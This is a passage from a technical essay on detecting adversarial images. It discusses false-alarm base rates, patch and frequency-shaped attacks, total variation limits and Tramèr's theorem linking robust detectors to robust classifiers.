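Carlini and Wagner write that the adversarial CIFAR-10 images remained indistinguishable from the originals, though they ran no test on people. They are probably right about the images made to fool the detector that reads inner layers, which differ from the originals by about one level on average. The images made to fool dropout differ by about five levels on average, and Sen and colleagues' participants noticed one kind of adversarial change at about two. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so the thresholds may differ. But if people can see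 a change of five levels in them, dropout helped the defender more than Carlini and Wagner acknowledge.

Later detectors often have weaker evidence behind them than these ten now do. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* uses principal components to make slightly altered copies of an image, and flags the image if the classifier labels any copy differently. It reports good results against an attack that had broken a simpler PCA defence, but that attack predates the new detector and so was not designed to exploit its weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that Hendrycks and Gimpel admitted that attackers might get around their methods and suggested combining several detectors.

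### False alarms when attacks are rare

Catching 81% of attacks with 28% false alarms might sound tolerable. Whether it is depends on how many of the incoming images are altered. If that share is p, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, then

share of alarms that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a website receives a million images, of which 1,000 are altered. The detector catches 810 of the altered images, but it also flags 28% of the 999,000 benign ones, which is 279,720. About 0.3% of the 280,530 alarms are correct. Somebody checking the flagged images would look at about 346 for each altered one, compared with 1,000 if they picked images at random.

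Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. Under the bell-curve model used for human inspectors, these detection and false-alarm rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5. A threshold that flagged only 1% of benign images would then detect about 19% of attacks, and still only 2% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at a detection rate of 81%, the detector could flag no more than about 1 benign image in 1,200.

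A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many attacks a detector misses or how many benign images it flags. On a test set with equal numbers of altered and benign images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms is 60% accurate. So is one that catches every attack but flags 80% of benign images. Every alarm from the first detector is worth investigating, but the second would flag so many benign images that it would be nearly useless on a real website. Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, or at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

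### Detectors and attacks in 2025 and 2026

The recent evidence is more scattered than Carlini and Wagner's survey and includes detectors built for narrower tasks. Demchenko and colleagues' adaptive attacks reduced detection to about chance or below, but the detectors they tested were built to identify AI-generated images, not adversarial images.

Other recent work deals with adversarial patches, which confine the change to one region. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) splits a greyscale version of the image into frequency bands using wavelets, which also record where in the picture each pattern occurs. It smooths the result, marks the regions that exceed a threshold in each band, merges the marked regions and blurs them in the image. The method uses several bands because an attacker with few constraints can put the pattern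 in any of them. The smoothing relies on physical patches usually covering a continuous area.

Such methods have less to find when a patch is faint. *IAP*, the attack whose patches people picked out in only 4.2% of pairs, reportedly makes several leading patch defences ineffective. It appeared in 2025, before the wavelet method, so its results don't show how that method would perform against it. They give the fourth premise some support, since the faintness that hides a patch from people also seems to hide it from these defences. But a defence that searches for conspicuous regions is a poor test of what software can do with exact pixel values. A defence built to find faint patches might do better.

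Attackers can also try to remove the statistical trace directly. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda of Doshisha University in Japan published a method for this, IFAP, in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), attacks that only keep the perturbation small often leave grain that doesn't match the picture's textures, and a filter for unusual frequencies can detect it. IFAP shapes the perturbation's spectrum to follow that of each image, whereas earlier frequency-based attacks used fixed bands.

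To see why this might work, suppose the perturbation adds noise that is uncorrelated with the image and has 5% of its amplitude at every frequency. The power at each frequency then rises by 0.25% on average, and the spectrum keeps its shape. A detector that checks for too much grain relative to broad shading would measure almost no change.

Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on pictures of house numbers, everyday objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. Doshisha University reports that the altered images were closer to the originals in structure and texture than those of existing methods, still fooled a range of classifiers, and withstood JPEG compression and blurring better. One of the measures, a new one, scores how closely the shape of the perturbation's spectrum matches that of the image's spectrum. IFAP should do well on that measure because it was built to match the spectrum.

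The university's account describes no tests on detectors or people, so the claim that IFAP images are harder to detect is still a prediction. Surviving JPEG compression doesn't confirm it, because a perturbation that compression fails to remove may still be detectable. A spectrum computed over a whole picture also doesn't record where each pattern occurs. In a photograph that is half gravel and half clear sky, noise with the right overall spectrum could still put gravel-like grain into the sky, where a viewer or a detector that checks noise residuals region by region might find it.

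## Whether any such detector can be reliable

IFAP aims to make altered images statistically ordinary. This is a different goal from making an alteration invisible, and an attacker can achieve either without the other.

### Hidden messages and recoloured walls

Messages hidden in images are usually invisible but often detectable. A simple way to hide one is to overwrite the last binary digit of every pixel value with a digit of the message. An even value such as 100 then stays the same or rises to 101, and an odd value such as 101 stays the same or falls to 100. Suppose 600 pixels started at 100 and 400 at 101. The digits of an encrypted message are effectively random, so overwriting leaves about 500 pixels at each value. The same happens to 102 and 103, and to every other such pair. A program can detect these suspiciously similar counts without the original image.

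*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) cites research on finding hidden messages alongside a 2019 paper on detecting adversarial examples in a similar way. The two problems differ because an attacker has to change the pixels that affect the classifier, whereas someone hiding a message can put it in the busiest parts of the picture. The attacker's perturbation only has to cause one wrong label, though, while a hidden message has to reach its recipient intact.

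The recoloured wall is the opposite case. The change is obvious next to the original, but the image's statistics may be ordinary. So the fact that people cannot see a change does not by itself show that software cannot detect it.

### The limit that does hold

Let P be the distribution of benign images, which gives the probability that a benign image falls in any given set, and let Q be the same for adversarial images. The total variation distance between them is the largest disagreement over any set B:

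TV(P, Q) = largest value of |Q(B) − P(B)|

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Now take B to be the set of images that a detector flags. Then Q(B) is its detection rate and P(B) its false-alarm rate, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this inequality to text, but the inequality holds for any data. If both distributions were known, a detector could reach the limit by flagging every image more likely under Q than under P.

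The formula doesn't depend on human vision. A person who flags images is also a detector, so human performance gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance. In the M-Attack-V2 study, the gap between viewers' detection and false-alarm rates at 8 levels was 20.5 percentage points. If that figure is accurate, the distance is at least 0.205, and a program might do much better than the viewers. If viewers had flagged equal shares of altered and clean images, the distance could still have been anything from 0 to 1. It would be exactly 1 if the attack always raised a pixel that is zero in every benign image.

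### A small shift in one image or a hundred

Suppose a detector measures one property of an image, such as the strength of its finest grain. Among benign images the measurement follows a bell curve, and the attack moves the whole curve up by 0.2 standard deviations. The best cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. It flags 54% of adversarial images and 46% of benign ones, so no detector using only this measurement can separate the two rates by more than 8 percentage points.

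If the detector receives 100 independent images, either all altered or all benign, it can average their measurements. The shift is still 0.2, but averaging divides the standard deviation by √100, or 10, so the altered and benign averages are 2 of the new standard deviations apart. The halfway cut-off flags 84% of the altered sets and 16% of the benign ones, a gap of about 68 percentage points. For n images, the limit on this gap is 2Φ(0.1√n) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

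| Images pooled | Largest gap between the rates | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 points | 1.7% |
| 10 | 25 points | 4.5% |
| 100 | 68 points | 37% |
| 400 | 95 points | 95% |

If the shift is half as large, the detector needs four times as many images. More generally, Chakraborty and colleagues note that the total variation distance between sets of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the two distributions are identical. They use this to answer an earlier claim that AI-written text is impossible to detect when the distance for a single sample is small. For example, someone checking whether a social-media account is a bot can pool many posts.

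The same arithmetic applies to parts of one image. If faint grain shifts the measurement by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 100 independent patches, the limit for the image is 68 points. Real patches share textures and camera noise, so the gain would be smaller, but combining patches is still one way software can detect a change too faint for a person to see anywhere in the image.

Like Grosse and colleagues' test on sets, pooling works less well when few of the images are altered. With 1 altered image among 99 benign ones, the average measurement rises by only 0.002. The largest gap that a cut-off on the average can achieve falls to 0.8 points, so testing each image separately would be better.

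The 8-point limit applies only to detectors that rely on this one measurement. The distance between the full distributions of images may be much larger, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the full distribution of photographs, which is unknown. Showing that an attack barely changes one statistic therefore doesn't prove that the attack is undetectable.

### When the attacker chooses the distribution

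The inequality takes the adversarial distribution as given, but an adaptive attacker chooses it. In the grain example, the attacker might also smooth each altered image until its measurement falls by 0.2 standard deviations. The two curves would then coincide, and pooling a million images wouldn't help a detector that uses only that measurement.

A reliable detector has to work against the least detectable distribution of images that the attacker can produce while staying within the budget and still fooling the classifier. In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) study a simpler problem, in which the attacker only has to make data from one source look like data from another. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible. Their "security margin" is the largest average distortion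 at which the defender can still tell the sources apart, given enough data. In the grain example, the margin would be 0.2 standard deviations, because an attacker allowed more distortion could make the two distributions match exactly. An attacker who must also fool a classifier may not be able to match them exactly.

*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) considers an attacker who can modify both benign and malicious data. It proves that this attacker has a dominant strategy, one at least as good as any other whatever the defender does. But it restricts the detector to first-order statistics, which count how often each value occurs and ignore where, so the detector couldn't distinguish stripes from a chessboard with the same number of black and white pixels. A strategy that is dominant against such a detector might still leave an obvious trace in the arrangement of the pixels.

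### A robust detector would yield a robust classifier

A theorem about worst-case attacks gives a better reason to doubt claims of reliable detection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that, given unlimited computing time, a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2.

The detector here is a classifier that may reject an image instead of labelling it. It is robust on an original image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

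- It gives x the correct label and doesn't reject it.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. The new classifier never rejects an input. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier copies the detector's label. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches every image within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

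Suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on x, a picture of a cat, and an attacker submits an altered image z within ε/2 of x.

1. If the detector accepts z, it must label it "cat", because z is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects z, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x.
3. The search may find some other accepted image, w, first. But w is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so w is within ε of x. The detector must therefore label w "cat" too.

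The classifier is right in every case, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε, and it does at least as well on unaltered images.

In a simple example, images are points on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. The detector accepts points within 1 of either animal and rejects the rest. An attacker who moves the cat by up to 8 can't reach the dog's zone, which starts at 9, so the detector is robust at 8. The classifier searches up to 4 in each direction for points the detector accepts. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, the search covers 0 to 8 and finds only cats. If the attacker moves it to 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and finds only dogs, so the classifier labels the cat a dog even though the detector still rejects the image.

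Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender writes 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", the recipient can detect one or two wrong digits but can correct only one. The recipient can tell that 011 is damaged, but would read it as "yes" even if the sender wrote 000.

### Two claims of 90%

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is an ordinary classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4 levels. Defence B can reject images, and has 90% robust accuracy at 8 levels. Researchers in 2022 would have doubted the claim about A, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% at 4 levels. The claim about B deserves as much doubt, because under the theorem B can be turned into a slow classifier that performs as well as A. Without the theorem, the claim about B is harder to judge, and many researchers considered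 detection the easier task.

Tramèr then examined 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave no robust accuracy, he calculated a minimum by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate from 100%. One detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 budget of 4. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a budget of 2.

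The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers that he describes as far better than the state of the art. The table gives seven examples: the detectors of Grosse and colleagues, Feinman and colleagues, Ma and Liu, Lee and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, Roth and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues.

| Detector | Images and budget | Robust accuracy implied by its claims | Best classifier at half the budget |
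|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 20 levels | at least 81% | 59% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10, 4 levels | at least 96% | 85% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L-infinity of 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, 26 levels | at least 7% | 5% |
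| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | at least 66% | 79% |

"Far better" is fair for the first two rows but not for all 12 detectors. Yu and colleagues' results, for example, imply an improvement of only 2 points. The calculated minimums may be too low, though, because one image can count towards more than one kind of error.

Most of these papers also tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as if they described the worst case. Some of the researchers may not have meant to claim that much. So the comparison is better evidence that a high detection rate against fixed attacks doesn't establish robustness than it is that 12 teams made impossible claims.

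### How the claims compare with classifiers in 2026

Classifiers have improved since then. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* reaches 75.28% at 8 levels and 93.6% on unaltered images. (*Auto-ART* (2026) gives a lower state-of-the-art figure, 70.69%, from a 2023 network.) A smaller budget can't make an attack more successful, so the network's accuracy at 4 levels must be between 75.28% and 93.6%. Defence A's 90% is in that range. The claim about defence B is therefore less surprising now than it was in 2022, although the list, unlike the older 79% figure, includes networks trained with extra data.

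Some published claims still look too good. Lee and colleagues' 2018 results imply a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at a budget of 10 levels, but the best network on the list reaches only 75.28% at the easier budget of 8. Ma and Liu's results imply at least 96% at 2 levels, but none of the 98 networks exceeds about 95.2% accuracy even on unaltered images. A network trained for a smaller budget might do better.

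### What the proof needs

Tramèr states the theorem for any metric. That includes the version of LPIPS with the square root, though not the version without it. But the proof uses very little about distance. It needs symmetry, so that if an attacker can turn x into z, the search can get from z back to x. It also needs the detector to withstand two permitted changes in a row, because the search may go from x to z and then on to w. (Making no change must count as a permitted change, too.)

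Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, use a closely related construction with general sets of permitted changes. They write U(x) for the images an attacker can reach from x with one change and U²(x) for those reachable with two. Neither paper applies the result to human vision, but the proof carries over if the permitted changes are those a person cannot see, because if x looks the same as z, then z looks the same as x. So a detector that withstands any two invisible changes in a row would yield a classifier that withstands any single invisible change.

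The requirement of two changes matters because two invisible changes can add up to a visible one. Suppose people can't see brightness differences of 4 levels or less. Then a brightness of 100 looks the same as 104, and 104 the same as 108, but 100 and 108 look different. A detector that catches every invisible attack but misses some slightly visible ones doesn't meet the requirement. In this example, it would yield only a classifier that withstands changes of up to 2 levels.

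This version of the theorem applies only to images that people can't tell from their originals, not to every image that they don't find suspicious, because the proof relies on a relation between two images.

The same reasoning covers some attacks that Tramèr left open, such as adversarial patches. A detector that withstands any two patches of a given size would yield a classifier that withstands one. Tramèr notes that the theorem itself doesn't apply to patches, because the usual measure of patch size isn't a metric. For instance, two patches in opposite corners don't make one larger patch.

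With recolouring, requiring two changes may not weaken the result. If an attacker can give a wall any plausible colour, painting it green and then blue has the same effect as painting it blue directly. A detector that withstands every such recolouring would therefore yield a classifier that also withstands them all.

### Whether computing time matters

The new classifier is far too slow to use. On a CIFAR-10 image with a search distance of 4 levels, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, giving up to about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. A cleverer search might miss the images it needs. The version based on human vision is even less practical, because the search would also have to determine which candidates look the same to people. So a fast, robust detector might exist even if no fast, robust classifier does.

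Tramèr replies that computing time doesn't seem to limit how robust classifiers can be. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new images, which seems to require more data. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so if a detection claim is true, it implies a slow but robust classifier that nobody currently knows how to build from the same data.

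Some later work suggests that extra computation can help. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs an artificial task in which a defence that keeps computing after it sees the input is provably stronger than any fixed model, but the task involves generating answers rather than classifying images. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues, which tested defences that do extra computation on each input and found that none improved on fixed ones. For image classifiers, the evidence still favours Tramèr's view.

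Gluch and colleagues also show that an attack can be undetectable for reasons unrelated to human vision. In one example, each input contains an encrypted bit and a readable copy of it. The encrypted bit is the correct label, and a classifier can get it by reading the copy. The attacker replaces the copy with a random bit, which is wrong half the time. Someone with the secret key could catch that half of the attacks, with no false alarms, by flagging every mismatch. Without the key, no efficient detector can do much better than guessing, even though the total variation distance between clean and attacked inputs is about 0.5. Photographs contain no such encrypted labels, so the example doesn't show that attacks on them are undetectable.

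Gluch and colleagues prove a more general result for attackers and defenders with limited computing power. If the stronger side has roughly the square of the other's resources, every learnable classification task has either a defence, or an attack whose inputs weaker defenders can neither label reliably nor distinguish from ordinary ones. The result doesn't determine which holds for photographs. They explain that Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to their setting because attackers may submit any input, not just one with small changes.

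### What rejection adds in practice

Tramèr's theorem also has a converse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε, which rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attack changes an image by at most ε, and the classifier mislabels the result, z. The image halfway between z and the original is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this halfway image correctly because it is robust at ε/2, so the detector finds a different label near z and rejects z. The detector may reject more benign images than the classifier mislabels, because it rejects any that lie close to a change of label.

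Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4 levels, and a detector had 37% at 8 levels.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a faster approximation that uses PGD to look for a nearby change of label. On CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, they report that adding rejection raised a small hardened network's robust accuracy from 44.8% to 63.4%. But another test in the same paper found 45.8% for a hardened network with rejection, so the benefit of rejection alone is uncertain. Their full method also retrains the network on each batch of incoming images before labelling them. It reached 73.9%, but it assumes that the defender can wait for a whole batch.

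They point out that 73.9% is below the 79% that classifiers had reached at half the budget. This makes the result plausible, but 79% was the best published figure, not a theoretical maximum.

### Detectors that only need to make attacks harder

A detector can be useful without withstanding every possible attack. The theorem assumes an attacker who can find any successful image within the budget, but many real attackers know little about the system or can try only a few images. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the dropout detector's success against attackers who didn't know about it.

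A detector can also help by forcing attackers to make changes large enough for a person to notice, as dropout may do. Robust accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit, because accuracy would be almost zero at any distortion budget large enough to allow the attack that evades dropout.

A weak detector may also catch an attacker who has to submit many slightly different images, using the classifier's answers to choose the next one. Suppose a detector flags 1% of these images and 0.1% of benign ones, which makes it nearly useless on a single image. If a website blocks any account after three alerts, it has about an 88% chance of blocking an attacker who submits 500 images and a 1.4% chance of blocking an honest user who uploads as many. These figures assume that the alerts are independent and that the attacker uses one account. An attacker could instead spread the images over many accounts, or prepare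 the attack on a substitute network and submit only the finished image.
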